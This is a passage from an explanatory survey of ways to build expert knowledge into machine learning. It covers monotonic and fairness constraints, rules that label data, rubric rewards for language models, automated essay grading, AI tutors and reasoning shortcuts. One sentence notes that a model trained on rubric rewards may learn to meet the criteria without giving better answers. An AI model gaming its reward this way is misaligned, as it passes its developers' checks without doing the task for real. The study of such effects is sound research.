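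One recommendation is to use constraints for requirements and penalties for preferences. Anyone can check a stated level such as 70%, whereas a developer can relax a penalty by lowering its weight, λ, and call it routine tuning. But a model that meets a requirement on its training data may break it on new data, whether the developer used the Lagrangian method or a fixed penalty. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) points out that penalties usually act only at the training examples, so the rule may fail elsewhere. A network with squared weights obeys the rule everywhere, including for groups and situations with no data.

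Hard constraints therefore suit rules without exceptions, such as conservation of mass, and rules that a model must obey before anyone will use it. Most teaching rules have exceptions. A soft constraint lets enough data override an expert's rule, which can correct a mistaken rule but can also discard a correct one if the data are biased.

### Gains with little data

Comparisons of the same network trained with and without rules show that the rules improve accuracy a lot when the training set is small and hardly at all when it is large. Each entry in the table gives the accuracy without the rules, then with them. The first two rows come from Xu and colleagues and the third from Zhang and colleagues.

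| Task | Rule | Little labelled data | All labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Each image shows one digit | 78.5% → 98.4% (100 images) | 99.34% → 99.36% |
| Pictures of clothing | Each image shows one kind of item | 69.5% → 86.7% (100 images) | 89.9% → 89.8% |
| Cardiovascular disease | Risk rises with blood pressure, age and body mass index | 56.6% → 68.6% (0.1% of the data) | 73.1% → 73.2% |

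The 12-point gain in the cardiovascular study came with 0.1% of the training data, which appears to be only about seven patients. A network can learn very little from seven patients, so the rules alone might have achieved most of that gain. Zhang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the rules without a network. With 2.5% of the data, the gain was 1.3 points.

Another test used a rule about delays in an aircraft's braking systems, with 11 training examples of the fault to be detected. The F1 score rose from 46.5% to 49.0%. With 20 such faults in the test set, this amounts to detecting half a fault more per run on average.

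For curves that rise and then level off, the advantage disappears even sooner. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) compared monotonic and unconstrained fits to the same points. The two differed clearly with five points, but with eight or more their errors were within about 6% of each other. *The Spectral Neuron* (2026) found the same pattern for more complex functions, where monotonic models performed slightly better when data were scarce and similarly when data were plentiful.

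Constraints do not always help when the data set is small, though. Koklev compared boosted trees with and without monotonic constraints on five data sets on loan defaults and bankruptcies. On the large sets, the constraints typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2%. The reduction was largest, at around 2% to 3%, on smaller sets where he had constrained many inputs. Zhang and colleagues also used one of the five sets, which contains records of 1,000 German bank customers, and found that a single soft rule about low account balances improved a neural network at every training size. The results may differ because of the number of constraints or the type of model.

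Results for noisy data are less detailed. In *Incorporating Prior Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, Muralidhar, Islam and colleagues (2019) penalized predictions that broke monotonicity or left an expected range, aiming to help models trained on limited and poor data. On simulated data and measurements of how much oxygen dissolves in water, performance improved by 4% to 42.7%, with an average of 19.5%. *DIM* also reports that modest penalties helped when the data were noisy and the signal weak. In the pass-rate example, this corresponds to falls caused by noise, which the constraint can smooth out.

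### When the data run in the wrong direction

In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied a hard constraint that a systematic effect in the data contradicted. They used data from 435 patients in a British trial to predict whether bladder cancer would return. It returned in 45.1% of patients at the least advanced stage, 28.4% at the next and 18.8% of those classed as carcinoma in situ, although clinicians expect the opposite order. The researchers suspect that patients with worse disease received more aggressive treatment, as the asthmatic pneumonia patients did, but they could not confirm this from their data.

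Researchers tested what a model had learned by making one feature of each patient worse and checking whether the predicted risk fell. In an ordinary boosted-tree model, the predicted risk fell in 74.3% of cases when they raised the tumour stage and in 90.2% when they added or worsened carcinoma in situ. This problem did not show in the AUC or in the agreement between predicted and actual rates. They then constrained seven features so that a worse value could not lower the predicted risk. This removed every violation, and the AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.718 before (p = 0.47).

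The constrained model almost stopped using stage instead of learning that a higher stage raises the risk. Stage fell to 17th of the 18 inputs in importance, and carcinoma in situ came last. The pass-rate example shows why. The rates fall from 45.1% to 28.4% to 18.8%, so the best non-decreasing fit is a flat line at the overall rate of 35.2%. Abbas and colleagues consider a model that ignores stage safer than one that reverses its effect. Restoring the true effect would require an estimate of its size, from better data or from an expert.

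An unchanged AUC might suggest that the constraints agree with the data, but Kriuk (2026) shows in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* that it need not. A model that ignores an input satisfies every rule about the direction of that input's effect, including a wrong one. So for the best models of each kind,

0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ cost of dropping the constrained inputs

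If other inputs carry the same information as the constrained ones, a model can do without the constrained inputs and perform almost as well, so any constraint on them seems to do little harm. Kriuk tested this on 26,681 wildfires by constraining the effects of temperature, humidity, wind and rain on severity. The constraints lowered the F1 score, averaged over three classes of severity, by 0.047 when the model also had each fire's coordinates, which served as a substitute for the weather, and by 0.347 when it did not.

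In the bladder cancer study, the other 11 inputs made up for the loss of stage in the same way. The evidence that the constraints have the right direction comes from established clinical risk tables, not from the AUC.

### Penalties on a model's reasons

A constraint on outputs still lets a model use the wrong inputs. In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed a penalty meant to make models "right for the right reasons". An expert marks the parts of each training example that should not matter, such as the background of a photograph, and the objective becomes

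label loss + λ Σ (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

where the sum covers the marked inputs. The derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ measures how much the output changes when input j changes slightly, so the penalty is zero if small changes to the background have no effect.

Marking thousands of images by hand is slow. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, avoid this by using artificial images. Their program pastes part of one picture into another and records where each pixel came from, which marks the image automatically. They report better results in classifying images and locating objects and actions.

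Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalizing a model for using wrong reasons does not ensure that it learns the right ones. An expert would have to list every wrong reason in advance, and a model penalized for one can switch to another. In the AutoThinking game, for example, a network penalized for relying on the number of small pieces of cheese could rely on big pieces instead. They also note that common methods for measuring which inputs a model uses are unreliable. The label loss and the penalty may also pull the weights in opposite directions, so that training slows or settles on a poor solution.

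Their own method trains the model to focus on the part of the image that justifies the label, which an expert highlights. Training alternates between two steps, one that reduces the label loss and one that makes the network's internal description of the whole image resemble its description of the highlighted part. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to distinguish drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round ones. They then tested the networks on bare triangles and circles, where guessing would give 50%. With 100 training images, evenly divided, accuracy was 62% with labels alone, 61% with the penalty of Ross and colleagues and 81% with the new method.

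The penalty often did no better than labels alone in their other tests too. But most of these tests used simple drawings in which one small region fully explains the label, and with 1,000 unevenly divided images the new method had no advantage either. Nagano and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty can work when the marks are exact and cover everything outside the object. Neither approach constrains what the model learns within the right region, so a network that uses only a pupil's written answer could still learn that "1/2" is wrong.

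### Fairness constraints and biased labels

Unlike the constraints described so far, which concern individual predictions, a fairness constraint compares groups. Under certain conditions, it can undo systematic bias in the labels. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for equal opportunity, which requires a model to accept the same share of qualified people (the true-positive rate) in each group.

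Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified, and the recorded features perfectly distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones. The labellers marked 30 of B's 50 qualified applicants as unqualified. Training measures the model's errors against these labels.

| Model | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total | True-positive rate in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the qualified in both groups | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100%, 100% |
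| Accepts the qualified in A, rejects all of B | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100%, 0% |
| Rejects everyone | 50 | 20 | 70 | 0%, 0% |
| Accepts everyone | 50 | 80 | 130 | 100%, 100% |

Without a constraint, training selects a model that rejects all of B, because that model makes 20 apparent errors in the group and the correct rule makes 30. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects all of B must also reject all of A, which adds 50 errors, so the correct rule now has the lowest total.

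The constraint works because the correct rule still satisfies it on the biased data. The labellers' mistakes reduced the number of positive labels in B, but the correct rule accepts all 20 that remain, just as it accepts all 50 in A. Correcting the answer key required an estimate of how often it rejected right answers. Here the analyst does not need to know how many labels are wrong, but must assume that the groups are alike.

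The theorem also covers missing people and imperfect features. Let r be B's share of the population and η the chance that even the best rule is wrong about someone. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of B's positive and negative cases that reach the data, and ν the share of B's positive cases that receive a negative label. Training with equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

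(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best rule produces fewer apparent errors than rejecting everyone, and the second that it produces fewer than accepting everyone. In the example, r = 0.5, η = 0, β₊ = β₋ = 1 and ν = 0.6, so the left-hand sides are 0.4 and 1. If the best rule were wrong about 30% of people, the first left-hand side would fall to −0.02, and the constrained model would reject everyone. With the same error rate, it would be 0.19 if B made up a quarter of the population, because a larger group A provides more correct labels.

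The proof also assumes unlimited data, labels for group A that are free of the bias, and mistakes in B's labels that affect qualified people at random, whatever their features. The best rule must accept the same share of each group and be wrong equally often in both. If it were wrong about 10% of people in each group but accepted half of A and a fifth of B, its true-positive rates would be 90% in A and 69% in B, so the constraint would exclude it.

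A faulty answer key would often break these assumptions. If it rejects "1/2" from every pupil, no group has correct labels. If only one school teaches pupils to write "1/2", the other school can serve as group A. But within the first school, the labeling mistakes would still fall mainly on pupils who work in a particular way, which the model may be able to recognize.

The choice of constraint also matters. Equalized odds also requires equal false-positive rates, measured here as the share of applicants labelled unqualified whom the model accepts. In the example, the correct rule accepts 30 of the 80 applicants in B with negative labels and none of those in A, so equalized odds would exclude it. Demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, can fail when people are missing from the data. If half of B's qualified applicants never appeared, the correct rule would accept a third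 of the recorded applicants in B and half of those in A.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) showed that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting. They extended the result to cases where the best rule's error rate varies from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit that is less than one half. They also proved a version for any distribution of data, but it requires the most accurate model of the chosen type to be fair already and robust enough to withstand the bias.

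*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) deliberately introduced label errors and found that they lowered the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate much more than having few examples of that group did. Even when label bias was weak, leaving the group out of the training data altogether gave fairer results than including it.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) adds to the model an explicit description of how the labels went wrong. On face photographs inconsistently labelled for whether the mouth was slightly open, this recovered part of the F1 score lost to labelling errors. But correcting the bias linked to one feature, such as smiling, did not guarantee fairness, because bias remained through other features correlated with it.

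## Turning expert knowledge into labels and written criteria

A constraint limits what a model can learn from its labels. Experts can also supply better labels, but few have time to label thousands of examples by hand. Instead, they can write rules that a program applies to every example. If the model works with language, they can also write criteria in ordinary prose.

### Rules that label examples

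In weak supervision, experts write short rules, called labelling functions, that each assign a label to an example or abstain. A label model combines the rules' outputs into a probable label for each example, and a classifier then trains on these labels. The classifier receives the whole example, so it can learn patterns that the rules do not cover and label examples on which every rule abstains.

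Suppose a school wants to mark 10,000 written answers to a question whose answer is one half. Its teachers write three rules:

- Rule A accepts an answer if the last line is "0.5".
- Rule B accepts an answer if the working contains the division 1 ÷ 2.
- Rule C accepts an answer if it contains the word "half".

Rule A is right about 80% of the answers, rule B about 70% and rule C about 60%. A rule with accuracy a gets the weight ln(a/(1 − a)), so the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. If A accepts an answer that B and C reject, the total is 1.39 − 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.13, and the probability that the answer is right is

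1/(1 + e^−0.13) = 0.53

A simple majority vote would mark this answer wrong, but the weighted vote marks it right by a narrow margin. Because the label is uncertain, the classifier can give it little influence.

The calculation assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common and that each rule is equally accurate on both. If only 30% of answers are right, the general formula in *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) adds ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 to the total, and the probability falls to 0.33. The formula also assumes that the rules make their mistakes independently.

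### When all the rules share a mistake

Many label models estimate the rules' accuracies without any correct labels, using only how often the rules agree. If two rules have accuracies a and b and make independent mistakes, then

2 × (share of examples on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Rules A and B agree on 62% of the answers, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 54%. The left-hand side is therefore 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08 for the three pairs. Combining the equations gives (2a − 1)² = 0.24 × 0.12/0.08 = 0.36 for rule A, so its accuracy is 0.8 if it does better than chance.

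Now suppose a fifth of the pupils write only "1/2". All three rules reject these correct answers and perform as before on the rest. The shared mistake makes the rules agree more often, so the same equations give higher accuracy estimates even though the rules' true accuracies have fallen.

| Rule | Accuracy without the shared mistake | True accuracy with it | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
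| A | 80% | 64% | 83% |
| B | 70% | 56% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 48% | 72% |

With the estimated accuracies, the label model gives a 98% probability that "1/2" is wrong. More answers would not help, because the bias is systematic.

Rules that draw on different kinds of evidence are less likely to share a mistake. *SALUS* (2026) uses weak supervision to find faulty answers in collections of database questions. Its rules fall into several categories, and the average correlation between rules from different categories was only 0.081. A small set of hand-labelled examples is another safeguard. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* estimates its rules' accuracies from such a set, which an annotation team labelled in a few hours. If a teacher marked 100 of the school's answers, about 20 would be "1/2", and the rules' mistake would be obvious.

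### Are a few correct labels just as good?

Once developers have some hand-labelled examples, they could also train a classifier on them directly. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, found that this often makes the rules unnecessary. They tested five weak supervision methods on eight English text datasets, with tasks such as sorting news by topic. All the methods fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text.

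Published versions of these methods used correct labels to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. Without those labels, the classifiers were no better than the rules' own labels. With about ten correct labels per class, training directly on them usually worked better than using them only to choose settings for COSINE, one of the best weak supervision methods. For finding names in text, direct training needed more labelled data to do better, from 50 to 400 sentences.

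The researchers then combined the two sources, training first on the rules' labels and then on the correct ones. With 50 correct labels per class (or 500 sentences), the rules added less than 1% on six of the eight collections. Zhu and colleagues also point out that writing rules requires someone who knows the subject and can turn that knowledge into a program.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that these collections were too easy. They confirmed that on four of six existing tasks, fewer than 200 correct labels matched the combined method. They built a benchmark, BoxWRENCH, from tasks with more classes, rare classes or specialist content. On two of these, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 classes and product reviews into 31, training on correct labels alone took more than 1,000 examples to match the combined method. The table gives scores for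 three other tasks. For each task, the first row is from the smaller training sets and the last uses all the correct labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Correct labels only | Rules, then correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair contract terms, 9 classes (F1) | 50 | 0.165 | 0.345 |
| | 200 | 0.347 | 0.582 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins, 10 classes (accuracy) | 100 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
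| | 401 | 0.684 | 0.726 |
| | 1,607 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| Requests to a voice assistant, 18 classes (accuracy) | 127 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| | 508 | 0.855 | 0.863 |
| | 2,033 | 0.898 | 0.899 |

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because one reports labels per class and the other reports the total. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels is about 13 per class. For the voice assistant, the rules added less than one percentage point at 28 labels per class, which is consistent with the earlier finding.

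Contract terms are the clearest exception. Fewer than 10% of the sentences are unfair, so 200 randomly labelled sentences include fewer than 20 examples across all eight kinds of unfair term. A law graduate student's rules could describe terms that the labelled examples hardly covered.

The quality of the rules matters too. For the chemistry task, Zhang and colleagues revised an existing set of rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. The share of the rules' labels that were correct rose from 55% to 63%, and training on correct labels alone then took about 1,600 examples to match the combined method, up from about 800. Rules are also easy to reuse. The researchers applied their English rules to Chinese and Japanese requests by translating the requests into English, and training on correct labels alone again took more than 1,000 examples to match the combined method.

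However, the benchmark somewhat understates how many labelled examples the rules require. The people writing the rules looked at 250 labelled examples for most of the new tasks and 24 for the contract terms, and the benchmark's totals leave these out. A simple majority vote was usually as good as any of the elaborate label models. FlyingSquid, which estimates each rule's accuracy from the agreement within sets of three rules, scored 0.352 on contract terms with 200 correct labels, hardly better than using no rules.

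Language models can now replace the rules. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compared two sets of training labels for a program that finds the relevant accounting regulation. People had checked one set of 1,616 pairs, and three language models had all agreed on the other set of 4,930. With one version of the program, the human-checked labels gave better results on regulations seen in training (6.2% compared with 4.7%), while the models' labels gave better results on new regulations (40% compared with 36%). The confidence intervals overlapped, but with only 25 new regulations in the test, the study could have missed a substantial difference. Agreement among models is also weak evidence of accuracy when they make the same mistakes, as they did when researchers used them as a source of priors.

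Correct labels are most useful where they contradict the rules. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of correct labels that matched the rules' labels. Performance was best when about half matched and fell considerably when more than 70% did. So a teacher who marks only the kinds of answers that the rules already handle well will do little to correct the rules' bias.

### Criteria as instructions and rewards

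A single label is of limited use for open-ended tasks such as answering a patient's question, because a reply can be good in some ways and bad in others. Experts can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a reply either meets or fails. Developers put these criteria in a language model's instructions, have another model grade replies against them, or use the grades as rewards in training.

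HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, has physician-written criteria for each conversation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such criteria into a reward with the formula

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and warnings about common errors 0.9.

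One of their examples concerns a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 units of bicarbonate, but a safe reply recommends about 150 in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3 points. A reply that does the calculation correctly but recommends all 780 units at once would fail the criteria for a safe dose, for explaining why treatment should be gradual and for warning about overcorrection. It would still earn 2.7 of the 5.3 points, or 51% of the reward. The researchers also tried having the grading model read the whole rubric and give one overall mark, which worked better in their main tests than adding up the weights of the criteria met.

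To compare sources of criteria, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. The model wrote 16 replies to each conversation, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and training made the better-graded replies more likely. The researchers then used the physicians' criteria to test the trained models on 1,000 other conversations.

| What the grader had during training | Test score |
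|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria of any kind were much better than none. Model-written criteria beat the physicians' by 1.1 points, but that lead is too small to count, because another experiment in the paper, apparently with the same setup, differed by 1.3 points (37.2% instead of 35.9%). Reference answers improved the model-written criteria by about four points. Since these answers stood in for expert guidance, the result suggests that experts can pass on much of what they know by writing good answers instead of criteria. But the same model graded replies in training and in the test, so some of the gains may reflect its grading biases.

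Writing criteria for every conversation takes experts a lot of time. *Health-SCORE* (2026) therefore condensed the criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench into a shared set that applies to many conversations. Models scored higher on the original criteria when they were given the shared set as instructions, and also when they were trained with it as a reward. The paper warns that a model trained this way may learn to meet the criteria without giving better answers.

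### What model-written criteria miss

A more recent experiment found that model-written criteria are a poor guide to improvement for a stronger model. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, collected replies from GPT-5.6-Terra to 105 HealthBench questions. Three other models wrote criteria for the same questions. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited each reply, changing as little as possible, to meet every model-written criterion, and the researchers counted how many of the physicians' criteria the edited reply met. Their measure is

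(physicians' criteria newly met − those no longer met) / those missed before the edit

If a reply missed ten of the physicians' criteria, and the edited version met two of those but failed one that the original had met, the result would be 10%. Across all the questions, the result was 11% for criteria written by Opus-5 and not clearly above zero for those written by the other two models.

Edits in the opposite direction had a large effect. When GPT-5.6-Terra rewrote its replies to fail all the model-written criteria, the replies no longer met 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before. Developers can therefore use model-written criteria to detect when replies have become much worse, for example after a change to the instructions, but the criteria are less useful as a target for improvement. The researchers found the same difference with most of the other models whose replies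 they tested.

The single-criterion results help to explain this. For 82% to 87% of the model-written criteria that a reply failed at first, editing the reply to meet the criterion did not change how well it met the physicians' criteria. Physicians and models seem to agree on the obvious requirements, which a strong model already meets, and to differ on the rest. This may also be why model-written criteria helped in the earlier experiment, where the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B still had obvious requirements to learn. However, Skalnes and colleagues edited individual replies and did not train a model on the criteria.

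The physicians' criteria are also imperfect. In one test, a model wrote deliberately poor replies by following criteria for an unrelated question. A physician's reply scored higher than one of these on the physicians' criteria only about 60% of the time.

### Grading essays with a rubric

Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and a language model can be given the same text as instructions. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that when models scored several traits of an essay separately, a few keywords for each trait generally worked better than full guidelines. The models were also too strict or too lenient by amounts that differed between traits. The paper recommends measuring the bias for each trait and correcting the scores accordingly.

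Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined whether grading models apply criteria such as grammar and vocabulary separately. They used 75 responses from an English test for Taiwanese students and 25 open models with up to about 10 billion parameters. Another model rewrote good responses to make them worse on one criterion at a time, and two trained raters checked the results. For each criterion, the researchers then calculated the average difference in a grading model's internal activity between the original and worsened responses, and used it as the "direction" for that criterion.

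The researchers then added these directions to a model's internal activity while it graded. If the model assessed grammar separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of a response with poor grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction. The advantage of the matching direction was only about 2% of the total effect, and the researchers could not detect it in any of the ten comparisons with reliable measurements. The result was the same for the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters. A teacher who adds a line about grammar to such a model's instructions cannot assume that it will change only how the model assesses grammar.

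Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may reproduce a habit of human raters, who tend to give an essay they like high marks for everything. The researchers chose models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Test providers usually fine-tune their grading models, so the result may not apply to the systems in use.

Systematic bias between groups of pupils is a separate problem. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Liu, Qi and Lu tested a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 on 880 essays from an English test. The model was more lenient than human raters with Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers, and most lenient with German speakers. It met the test provider's standard of reliability only for Spanish speakers. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so a school would have to repeat the comparison with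 its own model and pupils.

### Tutors that ignore what they know about a pupil

Instructions for a tutoring model can also describe the pupil, for instance by listing recent mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested whether this information matters. They took 75 situations from a program that teaches pupils to solve equations and removed one of five kinds of information at a time: the pupil's correct steps, the incorrect steps, the suggested next step, the skills involved or the hints shown. Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o wrote 1,350 replies. Of the 15 combinations of model and missing information, only Llama3-70B without the incorrect steps showed a significant change.

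Hooshyar and colleagues cite this as evidence that the replies changed only minimally, but the test was too strict to show that. Borchers and Shou compared each pair of replies to the same situation with pairs drawn at random from all the situations. To count as an effect, removing a pupil's mistakes therefore had to change a reply about as much as switching to a different equation and conversation would. A fairer test would compare the change with the ordinary variation between repeated replies to the same instructions. The study is not good evidence that the models adapted either, because one significant result in 15 tests is about what chance would produce.

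A newer experiment, *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), gave tutors false information instead of removing information. The tutors were five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-5-mini played pupils with algebra misconceptions that educators had identified. After five exchanges, the simulated pupil tried a new problem, and the success rate was nearly the same whether the tutor had received the pupil's actual misconception or a different one. Giving tutors structured information about the pupil's error produced no detectable improvement over tutoring without it (p = 0.263).

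The result depends on how realistic the simulated pupils were. In a related experiment with the same tutors, a grading model marked 81.3% of the pupils' final answers as successful, although only 42.1% matched the expected answer exactly. GPT-5-mini may be poor at imitating a pupil who stays confused, and if the simulated pupils recover after almost any explanation, the experiment can't show whether the diagnosis mattered. The tutors were also small models, much weaker than the best available in late 2026.

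Training can make AI tutors more responsive. *AdaTutor* (2026) compared several teaching strategies at the same point in a conversation and trained a tutor on the choices that worked best. After five exchanges, this tutor did significantly better than the strongest alternative on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. GPT-4.1-mini also tutored better when it used the strategies this tutor chose than when it used one fixed strategy throughout.

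Evidence from real students is more mixed. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 359 high-school students in which a program chose the tutor's teaching instructions to suit the conversation. When the program always chose the instructions it rated highest, 19.1% of conversations led the student to an exercise, compared with 19.6% for fixed instructions. A version that sometimes tried other instructions reached 28.1%. These figures measure engagement and do not show whether the students learned more.

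Few studies cover every step from gathering information about a learner to measuring what they learned. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Only 20 of the tutors kept an explicit estimate of what the learner knew, and 14 of these used it to choose what to do next. Nine studies combined such an estimate with an explicit teaching strategy and a measured outcome.

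A developer can also leave the estimate of a pupil's mastery to a separate model. Hooshyar and colleagues recommend this, citing an earlier comparison of an open language model with deep knowledge tracing. Even after extensive fine-tuning, the language model predicted pupils' answers less accurately, and it often changed its estimates of mastery in the wrong direction. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial with a similar division of work, in which a language model tutored students and a separate program adjusted the difficulty of their exercises. These students did better on an unassisted final exam than students who received the exercises in a fixed order.

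## How a model can obey the rules and keep the learned bias

A model can follow every rule experts gave it and still rely on a wrong connection it learned from the data. Researchers have studied this most closely in models that first turn raw input into named concepts and then apply the rules to those concepts. Developers usually have labels only for these models' final answers, so they don't check the concepts directly during training.

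### Right answers from wrong concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car that must decide from a camera image whether to stop. A neural network predicts two concepts, whether the light is red and whether a pedestrian is present. A fixed rule then makes the car stop if either is true. If the network outputs "red light" whenever a pedestrian is in view, the car still stops when it should, and the training loss is as low as if both concepts were right.

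This is a reasoning shortcut. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, α(g) the combination the network outputs for it, and β the rule that turns a combination into an action. The network has taken a reasoning shortcut if α(g) differs from g for at least one combination, but

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

Training only checks whether the two sides of this equation match. More images or cleaner labels do not help, because the equation already holds for each of them. Marconato and colleagues show that even unlimited data cannot identify the right concepts if the rule gives the same answer for several combinations of concepts and the network is flexible enough to confuse them. Developers had noticed such errors in early systems, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic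 account of them.

A shortcut does no harm if people use only the final answer, on data like the training data, but it becomes a problem when they use the concepts. Suppose a school's model offers help to pupils who lack a skill or have misunderstood the question. The model might output "lacks the skill" for pupils who are still learning the language of the test and only misread the question. Every offer of help would still be correct. But if the school later used the skill estimate alone to sort pupils into ability groups, it would place these pupils too low.

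### Counting the possible readings

An image of the road can show neither a red light nor a pedestrian, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. The car can go only in the first situation, so the network must classify that one correctly to get the action right. The other three all require a stop, so the network can classify each of them as any of the three without changing the action. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to classify the four situations with every action correct. One is the intended way and the other 26 are shortcuts.

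If M combinations lead to the same answer, that answer multiplies the number of readings by Mᴹ. With a third reason to stop, such as a stop sign, seven of the eight combinations would require a stop, and the number of readings would be 7⁷ = 823,543.

A new rule that depends on only one concept can expose the fault. Suppose the same network controls an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The table shows what happens when the network has swapped the two concepts.

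| True situation | Network's reading | Car: correct action | Car: actual action | Ambulance: correct action | Ambulance: actual action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Of the 27 readings, 23 lead to at least one wrong action by the ambulance, and 15 of those make it drive on in some situation with a pedestrian in the road. The remaining four readings, including the intended one, always detect the pedestrian, though three of them get the light wrong when a pedestrian is there.

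### Correct sums from misread digits

The MNIST-Half benchmark uses handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The network classifies each digit separately, but the labels give only the sum of each pair, and the training data contain just four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two determine how the network classifies 0 and 1. The other two leave three possible ways to classify 2, 3 and 4.

| Digit in the image | Intended reading | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
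|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct sums | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct digits | 100% | About 41% | About 41% |

The 41% is the share of zeros and ones among the test images. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) tested several ways of combining rules with a network on this task. The paper's own method, which encodes the rules as a matrix, and an existing system called NeurASP both recognized 41.1% of the digits, which is the result a shortcut would produce.

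Logic Tensor Networks, which treat truth as a matter of degree, did worse, recognizing 19.1% of digits. DeepProbLog, which calculates the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the concepts, recognized 0.2%. Takemura and Inoue attribute these results to shortcuts too, but any network that gets all four sums right must recognize zeros and ones. A score far below 41% therefore means the network had not learned the sums either.

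The researchers then added the sum 0 + 2 = 2, which should be enough because it fixes the reading of 2 and therefore those of 3 and 4. Yet their method reached only 68.3%, and it needed two more sums, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4, to reach 99.5%. With just the first extra sum, NeurASP reached 97.4% when its rules listed the digits behind each total, but stayed at 41.1% when they stated addition in general form. Training can therefore fail to find the intended reading even when it is the only one that fits. The listed rules also supply much of the answer, since a rule that a total of 5 means a 2 and a 3 is close to a label for the digits.

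### Rules that never apply

A model can also satisfy an "if" rule by never predicting that its condition is true. Takemura and Inoue removed the labels from all images of sixes and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The table shows the results on MNIST.

| Method | All digits recognized | Upside-down sixes not classified as 9 | Sixes recognized |
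|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

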